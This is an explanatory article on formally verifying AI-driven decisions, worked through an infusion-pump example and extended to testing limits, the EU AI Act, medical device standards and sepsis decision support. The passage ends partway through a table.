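# Formal verification of AI-driven decisions in medicine, finance and critical infrastructure

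## What a proof about an AI decision says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system obeys a stated rule. Testing checks the system only on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input that a mathematical model of the system allows, including those nobody thought to try. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical devices written partly by staff of a verification company, dates the first work on proving properties of programs to the 1960s and the earliest safety cases built on proof to around 1990.

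An AI system that takes part in a medical, financial or engineering decision usually produces a number or a request, and ordinary software turns that output into an action. An invented example will serve for the whole of this section. A hospital patient receives a painkiller from an infusion pump, which pushes liquid from a syringe into a vein. An AI reads the patient's record and proposes a rate, *r*, in millilitres per hour. A short piece of code then sends the pump a command, *u*, which is the smaller of *r* and 5:

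*u* = min(*r*, 5)

A specification is the rule to prove, written precisely enough for a computer to check. For example, "*u* ≤ 5 for every value of *r*" is a specification, but "the pump should not give too much" is too vague to be one. An assumption is a statement about the system or the world that the proof relies on without checking, for instance that the pump delivers the rate it receives. An environment model is the set of equations, or the state machine, that represents the patient, market or grid in the proof. Even pure software has an environment. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes program proofs of about 600,000 lines that rest on a formal description of a processor and of the Linux operating system, and that description has to match the real processor and operating system.

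When a rule fails, a verification tool can often return a counterexample, a specific input or sequence of events that breaks the rule. Malhotra and colleagues think counterexamples are the main value of verification, since they give an engineer the exact failing case to repair. A tool can also run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer.

### How the tools reach a result

To prove that the command *u* = min(*r*, 5) never exceeds 5, a solver searches for a counterexample, an *r* that makes min(*r*, 5) greater than 5. Most solvers repeat three steps described in the survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*. They guess whether a condition is true, work out what follows, and try the opposite guess if they reach a contradiction. The only condition that matters here is whether *r* is at most 5. If it is, *u* equals *r* and cannot exceed 5. If it is not, *u* equals 5, which does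 not exceed 5 either. Both cases end in contradiction, so no counterexample exists and the claim holds. If the programmer had typed "max" instead of "min", the solver would have found a counterexample such as *r* = 6. The result depends on describing the machine's arithmetic correctly. In an example from the survey, a search routine adds two numbers to find the middle of a list. With 32-bit integers, 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ comes out as −2³¹, and a solver that reasons about ideal whole numbers would miss the fault.

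A model checker suits systems that move through stages. It works on a description of the design that lists the states the system can occupy and the steps between them. It finds every state reachable in one step from the starting state, then every state reachable in two, and so on until it finds no new ones. Suppose the pump software also has a pause button, and on resuming it sends the last proposal it stored. The model checker would return a trace: the AI proposes 8, the code sends 5 but stores 8, the nurse pauses the pump, the nurse resumes, and the pump receives 8. The system breaks the rule even though the line of code that takes the minimum is correct. The number of states multiplies with every added component, so engineers simplify the design first and then have to argue that the simplification left out nothing that matters.

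A proof assistant checks an argument written by a person or an AI. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel must accept every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became good at finding bugs in 2026 and that a short spike of bugs came to light in Lean's kernel and in rival checkers. Lean's developers encouraged more independent checkers, and Breitner built one with a proof that it is correct.

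In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it with that checker a day later, without anyone having to read all 17 million lines. People did have to read the statement being proved, because the first of the four criteria was that the Lean version of the hypothesis is the right one. Another was that the library proves exactly that version.

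Skipping those checks is risky. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, examines a large batch of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, the post counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have been misled. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptography, notes more generally that a misstated theorem can pass the kernel while establishing nothing.

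### Three claims about one infusion

Claim A is that the command never exceeds 5 ml per hour. The two cases above prove it. The proof does not depend on how the AI arrives at *r*, so the claim holds even if the model is bad, hacked or replaced by a random number generator, and it still holds after any retraining.

The assumptions behind claim A all concern the software and hardware after the AI. First, the code that takes the minimum has to be the only route to the pump, which is easy to get wrong, as the pause button showed. Second, the AI's proposal has to be an ordinary number. Many programming languages have a special "not a number" value that fails every comparison, and a carelessly written minimum will pass it to the pump. Third, the machine code has to do what the source code does. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper on security software that AI agents wrote and a prover checked,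 lists this among its assumptions because its proofs concern the source code and its compiler is unverified.

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes a real guard of this kind for insulin pumps, which people with type 1 diabetes wear to control their blood glucose. A neural network proposes doses, a much simpler formula computes its own dose from current readings, and the guard limits how far the network's dosing can exceed the formula's to about three hours' worth of background insulin. Unlike a fixed limit of 5, this limit changes with the patient's readings. In simulations on 21 virtual patients, the researchers made the network order ten times the right dose. Average time in the healthy glucose range fell from 88.44% to zero without the guard and to 78.22% with it. The proofs cover key functions of the code, not these simulated results. The team verified those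 functions in one programming language, Dafny, and translated them by hand into another, Swift. Line-by-line translation and unit tests support the assumption that the two versions match.

Claim B is that the AI itself never proposes more than 5, for any input in a stated range. This needs a proof about the trained model. Take a toy model with a single input, a pain score *p* from 0 to 10:

*r* = 2 + 0.5 × max(0, *p* − 4)

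The model proposes 2 for scores up to 4, then the proposal rises steadily to 5 at a score of 10, so claim B holds on that range but not beyond it. If a nurse types 100 instead of 10, the model proposes 50. Claim B does not cover that input, but under claim A the command is still 5. Claim B is much harder to prove than claim A, yet it protects less against this kind of error.

Unlike claim A, claim B implies that the guard never has to step in for inputs in the range. The same method can prove finer rules, such as that the proposal never rises as the patient's breathing slows. But a real network chains together thousands or millions of terms like the "max" above, and each one can double the number of cases, so specialists use shortcuts such as bound propagation, which carries whole ranges of values through the network at once. The proof also assumes that the device runs the same model that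 was verified, so a retrained model needs a new proof. For an AI that reads doctors' notes, even stating the range is a problem, because nobody has a formula for every note a doctor might write.

Claim C is that the drug level in the patient's blood never passes a limit, say 0.6 mg per litre. Now the proof needs a patient. The simplest model treats the body as one well-stirred tank:

*V* × d*L*/d*t* = *c* × *u* − *K* × *L*

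Here *L* is the drug level, *V* the volume of the tank in litres, *c* the concentration in the syringe in mg per ml, and *K* the clearance, meaning the litres of fluid that the body clears of the drug each hour. If *c* is 1, claim A implies that at most 5 mg of the drug enters per hour. At the limit of 0.6, a patient with a clearance of 10 loses 6 mg per hour, which is more than can enter, so a level that starts below the limit cannot cross it. The same argument works for any clearance of at least 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8.3 litres per hour. It uses claim A but not claim B, so even a claim about the patient's blood can be proved without proving anything about the AI.

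Claim C instead depends on several assumptions about the patient. The body must behave like a single tank, the patient must get no other dose of the drug, and clearance must stay above 8.3 even if the kidneys begin to fail during the night. Serious patient models have more parts. *SENTIL* (2026) presents a tool for checking systems as they run. In its insulin pump example, it varies the noise of the glucose sensor and six bodily quantities, including insulin sensitivity, carbohydrate absorption and body weight. It checks 1,000 simulated courses of treatment, which is sampling rather than proof. Venugopalan and colleagues did prove a property that refers to the wearer's actual glucose level. The running program cannot access this value, so they represented it only in the proof and assumed that the sensor stays within its manufacturer's error bounds.

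### A true proof and a harmed patient

Suppose now that someone enters the wrong drug concentration, setting the pump to 1 mg per ml when the syringe contains 5 mg per ml. The AI proposes 5 ml per hour, the code sends that rate, and the pump delivers it exactly. The patient receives 25 mg per hour, five times the expected dose. With a clearance of 10 litres per hour, the drug level climbs towards 2.5 mg per litre, more than four times the limit.

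Claim A remains true throughout because it does not involve concentration, and claim B is also true. The proof of claim C is correct, but it applies only to patients who receive the drug at 1 mg per ml. This patient is receiving a different concentration and may stop breathing.

The mistake is ordinary. According to the patient-safety organisation ECRI, a nurse programming a modern pump manually chooses the drug and its concentration, and the pump converts between dose and flow. According to a contribution to the APSF newsletter (2000) on pumps that let patients dose themselves with painkillers, the user simply has to enter the exact concentration, and it is almost impossible for the manufacturer to design the error away. That seems too pessimistic, because a barcode reader could check the setting against the syringe's label. The proof would then rest on a better assumption, that the pharmacy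 labelled the syringe correctly.

A specification can also be too loose. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study of a neonatal intensive care unit, reports a case in which the prescription was 0.03 ml per hour but the pump was set to 0.3. This tenfold overdose is still far below a cap of 5. The cap also doesn't rule out doses that are too low. If the code were replaced with a line that always sends zero, claims A and C would still hold, but the patient would be left in pain.

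Deliberately damaging the code in this way and checking whether the proof still succeeds is a practical method for finding gaps in a specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents built verified checking programs, discusses this method and acknowledges that no proof can show that a specification is adequate. People who know the ward have to judge whether it is.

Malhotra and colleagues recommend keeping a written register of assumptions and, while the system runs, monitoring those that no proof has settled. The monitor in the insulin system of Venugopalan and colleagues compares the measured change in glucose with its own prediction. It stops insulin if glucose is falling at least 30 mg per decilitre per hour faster than predicted, and hands control to the wearer if the mismatch lasts more than two hours. The monitor doesn't need to identify the cause, but it does need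 a continuous sensor. Without one for the painkiller in its patient's blood, the hypothetical pump would have to rely on an indirect measure, such as breathing rate.

### Where a proof can attach

A proof can cover a run-time guard, the small component that checks or limits each action, as in claim A. It can cover the trained model, as in claim B, by establishing a property of the network's outputs over a stated range of inputs. It can also cover the rules for an AI agent, a system that requests actions such as payments or prescriptions. A policy gate lets a request through only if written rules permit it. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's cloud division has used Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what. Finally, a proof can cover the surrounding software. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) examines the screens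 and buttons of a syringe pump. In the insulin system, verification exposed bugs in the user settings, although the core dosing algorithms were correct.

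## What testing can show, and which decisions need more

Developers usually test a trained model by running it on cases it has not seen and counting the errors. A hospital could test the AI that proposes infusion rates this way, with pharmacists judging each proposal. Even if they judge 1,000 proposals and find none dangerous, the AI may still propose a dangerous rate tomorrow. They can use the result only to calculate an upper limit on how often that happens, and the calculation is short.

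### How many trials a claim needs

Let *p* be the probability that the AI gets a single case dangerously wrong. If *p* is the same for every case, and one failure does not make another more likely, the probability that *n* cases in a row go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the pharmacists need so many clean cases that an AI failing at rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of producing them:

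(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3 ÷ *p*. The 1,000 clean proposals therefore support a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. For a limit of one in 10,000, the exact formula gives 29,956 clean cases, or about 30,000. If one case fails, the total number of cases needed rises to about 47,000.

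A large hospital group could collect 30,000 judgments, but aircraft and nuclear plants need much lower failure rates. By the same formula, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years.

Two papers from 1993 are the standard source of this argument for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA first explained why software has a failure rate even though it does not wear out. A program is either right or wrong on each input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. Butler and Finelli then took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights and calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. The wait is over a million years on one machine and 114 years on 10,000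 machines running side by side.

They also asked whether it would help to fix bugs during testing and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear (the match with the figure above is a coincidence).

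*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same argument. Butler and Finelli quote an earlier remark by Littlewood that a system might conceivably be this reliable, but nobody could confirm it soon enough to be useful. A Bayesian version of the calculation is just as discouraging. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000.

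Butler and Finelli concede that testing takes less time for a system that decides rarely in use but runs quickly in a test. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their requirement takes 1.3 years of testing. At one input a month, it takes 16 days. They set such systems aside because their paper concerns real-time software, which rarely runs so slowly, but an AI that assesses loan applications or reviews a patient's medicines once a month does. Running such a model on a billion cases is easy, but marking its answers is difficult because somebody has to know the right answer to each case.

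Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that avionics needs, but questions whether the software has to achieve it alone, since something else may catch its failures before they cause harm. If an independent safeguard stops 99 of every 100 dangerous outputs, the software can fail a hundred times as often without causing more accidents. But then engineers need evidence about the safeguard, and about whether it tends to fail on the same cases as the software. Butler and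 Finelli doubted that anyone could demonstrate such independence at very low failure rates.

### When the number stops being valid

The failure rate *p* depends on both the AI and the cases it meets. If the hospital tests the AI on adult wards and then uses it for newborns, the 30,000 clean cases provide little evidence about how often it will fail on the new ward. The cases must also be independent. If they came from 300 patients with 100 proposals each, the pharmacists have seen far less variety than they would have in 30,000 cases from different patients. Butler and Finelli add that if *p* drifts over time, testers have to estimate it again for each period, which takes even more testing.

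A model update raises a similar problem because, strictly, the count goes back to zero with every new version. A vendor that retrains its model every month would need 1,000 clean cases a day to maintain a claim of one in 10,000. For some software, a small update changes little. *Formal methods + AI*, an article by Galois, a company that sells verification research, explains why this is a weak assumption for neural networks. For the function *y* = 2*x*, tests at 2 and 2.1 also settle every value in between, because the function is smooth. Neural networks often aren't smooth, so noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a dog as an ostrich. Training the same model again also produces a different network each time.

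Failure rates estimated from random tests are least reliable when there is an adversary, because the estimate assumes that cases arrive by chance. Suppose a payment system wrongly approves one request in a billion. It has a 99.997% chance of passing 30,000 random tests. But a thief who finds the bad request can send it repeatedly, so the failure rate for the thief's requests is 100%. More random testing helps little. Security testers do much better by searching for bad inputs deliberately, but even if they find none, they may have missed some.

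### What testing measures and a proof does not

Testing can show some things that proof cannot. A pump that never delivered any drug would still obey a proved limit of 5 ml per hour. Only observation of real patients can show that they are in less pain, or that the AI does better than the nurses did without it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether the developers built the system according to its specification. Validation, which no proof can provide, checks whether the system meets the needs of its users and of society.

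A clinical trial is the most direct test of benefit, but Galois points out that any trial is limited in length, may attract unrepresentative participants and may not predict long-term use. Developers use several other methods before and alongside trials.

Simulation replaces the patient or the power grid with a computer model. Developers can then try dangerous situations safely and make rare events happen often. Simulation also changes the 1993 calculation, because a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on 10,000 machines gets through 3 billion hours in about 12 days. But this would measure the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulated patients never have failing kidneys, 3 billion hours will not reveal what the AI does when a real patient's kidneys fail. A simulation depends on a model of the environment, just as a proof does. It can use a much more detailed model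 than a proof usually can, but it checks only the courses of events that it runs.

In shadow running, the AI receives live data and makes decisions, but nobody acts on them. The hospital records each proposal and compares it with what the staff did. The cases are real, including ones nobody would have thought to simulate, and a bad proposal harms no one. However, shadow running does not test how the AI handles the consequences of its own decisions. If it proposes 4 ml per hour and the nurse gives 2, what happens to the patient afterwards follows from 2, so the record cannot show whether the AI would have handled the consequences of 4. It also cannot show whether staff become less careful once the AI is in charge.

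Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin of error for its next prediction. Suppose a model predicts blood glucose an hour ahead, and a clinic has 99 old predictions to compare with the actual readings. The clinic sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 30 mg per decilitre. If the next case resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than 30. The clinic doesn't need to know how the model works, which makes the method attractive for large neural networks.

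The guarantee is mathematically proven, but it holds only on average and assumes that future cases resemble past ones. If one patient in ten is a child, a method with 95% coverage overall could cover 99% of adults but only 60% of children. A change of sensor or a new kind of patient can invalidate the guarantee. Very small error rates also require too much data, because computing a margin that fails only once in a billion cases takes about a billion past cases.

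### Five criteria for a proved limit

Whether testing is enough depends on the decision. Galois suggests asking how serious a wrong answer would be, how well the tests represent real use, and how smooth the model is. The answers show when tests are weak, but not whether a proof is possible. A fuller list has five criteria.

Severity is the harm that one wrong decision can do. Galois contrasts a model that recommends films from a fixed list with one that drives a car. The number of decisions also matters. A system that makes a million decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong will fail 100 times a day. People can tolerate 100 bad film recommendations a day but not 100 overdoses.

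Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, as with a fatal dose. A wrong bank charge is reversible because the bank can refund it, and the bank can also learn from the error.

The third criterion is whether a person has time to notice a wrong decision and act before it causes harm. A controller that makes ten decisions a second and fails once in 10,000 decisions fails about every 17 minutes, and no supervisor can review ten decisions a second.

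The fourth criterion is whether people can state the rule in quantities that the system can measure. "Never send more than 5 ml per hour" meets this criterion, but "Never miss a stroke on a brain scan" does not, because nobody can define a stroke as a formula over pixel brightness.

The last consideration is whether a trusted model of the environment exists. For the infusion pump, only the limit on the drug level in the blood needs one. Engineers trust the equations for electrical circuits from long experience, but no comparable equations exist for how traders will react to a large order.

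How much a decision needs a proved limit depends on the severity, irreversibility and speed of the possible harm. The proof is more feasible when the rule can be measured and the environment can be modelled well. A rough scoring of five decisions shows how much need and feasibility can differ.

| Decision | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Time to step in | Measurable rule? | Trusted environment model? |
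|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of a painkiller infusion | Can be fatal | Only if staff notice early | Minutes to hours | Yes, a maximum rate | Yes, within stated limits |
| Disconnecting a power line | Can black out a region | Partly, by reconnecting | Often under a second | Yes, current and voltage | Yes |
| Priority of an emergency call | Can be fatal | Often not | Minutes | Only in part | No |
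| Refusing a consumer loan | Financial | Mostly, on appeal | Days | Only in part | No |
| Recommending a film | Trivial | Yes | Not needed | Hardly | No |

The infusion and the power line are good candidates for proof. The emergency call also has a high need for proof, but its most important rule, that the sickest caller comes first, can't be written as a formula. Engineers can still prove something narrower, such as that a call marked "not breathing" always reaches a human dispatcher within ten seconds. They can also reduce the need for proof by changing the decision itself. For example, a bank can hold large payments for an hour before releasing them, which makes them slower and easier to reverse. Sometimes the AI should advise and a person should decide, provided that the person has enough time to disagree.

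### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also sorts AI systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of the Act's rules on robustness, notes that the law defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The study also notes that a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before it can carry the CE mark.

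Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use or because it belongs to a product already covered by the safety laws in Annex I. AI in medical devices falls under Annex I. Emergency dispatch and patient triage systems fall under Annex III because, according to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they make decisions in very critical situations for life and health. In finance, Annex III includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not automated trading, although trading is far faster. According to the law firm William Fry, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if any of its functions is high-risk under Annex III.

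AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, narrowed that term to components meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. The Commission also excludes an AI that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand every 15 minutes. It acknowledges that the system's errors could affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the system and the harm. An engineer deciding where to use a proof should not rely on that boundary, because an AI can also contribute to a blackout indirectly.

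The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment, triage and infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. A device maker that sells its first unit in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same model for years.

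Two articles contain the technical duties that matter most here. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design where technically feasible, and bring the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". Before the system goes on the market, they must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. *Article 15*, in the Commission's text, requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand errors and inputs that attackers craft to mislead them. Providers must state the accuracy level in the instructions.

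Neither article requires a mathematical proof, though such a duty would belong in these articles, and neither sets a failure rate or a confidence level. A provider that sets its own threshold at one failure in 10,000 could reasonably have to show 30,000 cases without a failure, but Article 9 would equally allow a threshold of one in 100 if that were "appropriate to the intended purpose".

A proof can still count as evidence. Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, and a verified guard that takes over from a faulty AI fits that description. *SoK* observes that the Act's obligations work as specifications, although nobody has written them in a specification language. Somebody has to turn "as resilient as possible" into a rule such as "the command never exceeds 5" before a proof can show that the system meets the rule. Even then,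 the proof cannot replace evidence about staff, procedures and oversight.

Technical standards were supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially published for the purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published one such standard, on quality management. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* (2024), an international standard, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. It is not yet harmonised under the Act, so a provider that follows it gains evidence but no presumption of compliance.

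## Dosing, prescribing and other decisions in medicine

When an AI proposes a dose in a hospital, the dose usually goes through several checks before it reaches the patient. Prescribing software compares the order with the patient's allergies and other medicines. A pharmacist reviews it, a nurse programs the infusion pump, and the pump compares the rate with stored limits. Other decisions go through fewer checks. An automatic insulin pump, for example, acts on its own calculations every few minutes without anyone approving each dose.

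The limits in a hospital pump come from a drug library, a file in which pharmacists list each drug, its usual concentrations and its permitted rates, often separately for each kind of ward. A soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse can override, while a hard limit blocks the infusion until the nurse enters a rate within it. A hard limit works like the cap of 5 ml per hour in the infusion example, but its value is chosen for the drug and the ward.

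Because the library is data rather than code, programmers could prove once that the pump never exceeds the hard limits in any library the hospital loads. Pharmacists would still have to choose the limits, and a hard limit that is too low blocks a dose that an unusual patient needs. Many limits are soft for this reason, but nurses who see frequent warnings get used to overriding them. On many pumps, a nurse can also start an infusion without choosing a drug from the library, and then the library's limits don't apply.

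The five criteria for a proved limit give very different results across medicine.

| Decision | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Time to step in | Measurable rule? | Trusted model of the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic insulin dose | Can be fatal | Partly, with sugar | Minutes to hours | Yes | Yes, for groups of patients |
| Automatic anaesthetic dose | Can be fatal | Yes, if staff support breathing | A minute or two | Yes, for rate and drug level | Yes for drug level, less for its effect |
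| Antibiotic dose | Kidney damage or a failed cure | Partly | Hours | Yes, drug level | Yes, with blood tests |
| Treatment advice for sepsis | Can be fatal | Partly | Minutes to hours | Only for extreme cases | No |
| Prescription renewal | Usually mild, sometimes serious | Mostly | Days | Yes for drug and quantity, no for wisdom | Not needed for drug and quantity |
| Reading a scan for a tumour | Can be fatal | Sometimes, at the next scan | Days to weeks | No | No |

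### Insulin, anaesthetics and antibiotics

A closed-loop system measures the patient, calculates a dose and delivers it automatically. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) lists four families of insulin systems that were on sale with American or European approval. One of them, Tandem's Control-IQ, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead with a simple linear regression, and a conventional control algorithm then adjusts the dose. Research systems replace the regression with a neural network.

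Bagheri and colleagues also collect ten detailed requirements for the controller from the diabetes literature. Some involve only values available to the device. For example, the controller must stop dosing once it has delivered a maximum amount, and suspend dosing if measured or predicted glucose falls below a threshold. Programmers can prove that the controller meets these requirements without modelling the patient. Another requirement is that blood glucose always stays between 70 and 180 mg per decilitre. Proving this would require a model of meals, exercise and illness, and a realistic model would probably yield a counterexample, since people with diabetes often exceed 180 after a meal even when treatment goes well.

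One item on the list seems to be a mistake. As printed, it requires the controller to infuse additional insulin while glucose is *below* its target, which would lower glucose further. The word "not" is presumably missing. Anyone who knows diabetes will notice the mistake, but a prover only checks whether the controller meets the requirement as written.

Insulin dosing has an unusually well-accepted environment model. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. It contained 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Developers who use it must still test their controllers in a human study.

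The FDA also has a regulation for automated insulin controllers that work with other companies' sensors and pumps. The maker must supply clinical data, specify which devices may connect, and trace every hazard to a control it has validated. It must also show that treatment stays safe when a connection drops and returns. Model checkers are good at finding faults of this kind, which depend on rare orderings of events, but the regulation calls for test results.

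Anaesthesia leaves less time, because propofol, a common anaesthetic, can stop a patient's breathing within a minute or two. The harm is reversible as long as an anaesthetist is in the room to ventilate the patient until the drug wears off. Since the 1990s, pumps in many countries have used equations to predict the level of propofol in the body, although measured levels often differ from the predictions by a fifth or more. A limit on the infusion rate or the predicted level is easier for engineers to specify than adequate unconsciousness, which monitors only infer from electrical activity at the forehead.

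Too little of the antibiotic vancomycin fails to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. Laboratories can measure its level in the blood, and doctors aim for a stated range. The rule and the patient model are about as good as they are for anaesthetics, but doses are usually many hours apart. This gives a pharmacist time to check each one, so a proved limit matters less.

### What device makers already have to show

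Makers of medical devices manage risk according to ISO 14971, an international standard. They list the hazards, work out how each could lead to harm, and estimate the risk from the probability and severity of that harm. They reduce risks that are too high, first by changing the design, then by adding protective measures such as alarms, and last by putting warnings in the manual. They then judge the remaining risk and continue to collect reports once the device is in use.

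The probability of failure is hard to estimate for software, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave in 1993. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, avoids this problem by having manufacturers classify software on the assumption that it will fail. Software is in class A if a failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, class B if a failure could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury.

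All three classes require a development plan, written requirements, tests of the complete software, and control of versions and reported problems. Class B adds a documented architecture, checks on individual units of code, and tests of the units working together. Class C adds a detailed design for every unit, a plan that names the coding standards, methods and tools, and stricter criteria for accepting a unit, for things like fault handling and memory use.

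Makers may take protection outside the software into account when they choose its class. An independent guard that limits the dose could put the AI behind it in a lower class, while the guard itself belongs in class C. That gives a maker a commercial reason to focus formal verification on the guard, which is small enough to meet the strictest requirements.

Retraining is a separate problem because a changed device may need a new application to the FDA. Since 2022, US law has let makers avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance how they intend to change the model, which tests each new version must pass, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release versions that stay within it. The tests in a plan usually measure accuracy on a sample of cases, so they have the statistical limits of any sample, whereas a proved cap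 on the dose would carry over to every version.

The FDA received about 56,000 reports of incidents related to infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009. It now recommends an assurance case for these pumps, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim is that the pump is safe for its purpose, the claims below it address individual hazards, and the evidence at the bottom can be a test report, an analysis or a proof.

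Bagheri and colleagues sketch such a case for an insulin controller in two parts. The first is an argument that the dosing algorithm is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and the second is an argument that they are accurate enough. The first part is suited to formal proof, with accurate predictions as an assumption. The second depends mainly on patient data, although they also use formal verification to check a neural network against facts of metabolism, such as that insulin lowers glucose.

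### Proofs about pumps and pacemakers

The FDA does not require a mathematical proof for any of this, and neither do the European Union's device rules or IEC 62304. However, FDA researchers worked with the University of Pennsylvania to develop a reference model of a pump that lets patients dose themselves with painkillers, and they checked the model with formal methods. FDA staff also helped to verify the user interfaces of medical devices with a proof assistant.

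Pacemakers became a standard exercise for verification researchers after Boston Scientific, a manufacturer, published the requirements of an older model in 2007. A pacemaker suits model checking because its rules concern time, such as the longest permitted gap between two heartbeats. But some dangers appear only when the model includes a heart. A paced beat in the lower chambers can travel backwards to the upper chambers, where the pacemaker senses it, treats it as a natural beat and paces again. This loop can keep the heart racing at the device's maximum rate, so a proof that the pacemaker never exceeds that rate does not rule it out. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania therefore modelled the heart as a state machine with clocks and checked it together with the pacemaker.

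In September 2026, Malhotra and colleagues described how proofs for artificial organs could fit into each stage of IEC 62304. During planning, engineers write down the properties to prove and establish that they can rely on the proof tools. For each unit of code, they write a contract that states what the unit needs from the rest of the program and what it guarantees in return. A prover then checks that the code meets its contract for every permitted input, and the engineers still run unit tests. When they combine the units, a model checker explores every possible order of events. The engineers must also argue that the model matches the code and that the contracts together imply what the model checker has shown.

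For the complete system, the team adds a model of the pump and the patient. With this model, they can calculate the longest possible alarm delay rather than rely on the longest delay seen on the test bench. At release, the risk file lists the unproved properties and the known defects. After a change, the team repeats only the proofs that the change has broken.

Three of the paper's authors work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of work, and the paper describes a procedure without applying it to a device. It also oversells the procedure in places. Malhotra and colleagues write of "a device that will never compromise a patient's life", then concede a few lines later that a proof covers only the specified properties, under the recorded assumptions. The procedure is also meant for conventional code. A trained network does not divide into units with separate contracts, so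 the procedure suits the guard around an AI much better than the AI itself.

### Advice on treating sepsis

Sepsis is a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors in intensive care treat the falling blood pressure it causes with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give. The AI Clinician, a research system, recommends doses of both. It learned from hospital records by reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward was the patient's survival for 90 days.

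In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions with the help of expert clinicians, then searched 984,269 decision points in the records for cases where each could arise. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid the circulation holds.

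| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | How often clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | Mean blood pressure below 55 | 15,630 of 29,089 cases (53.7%) |
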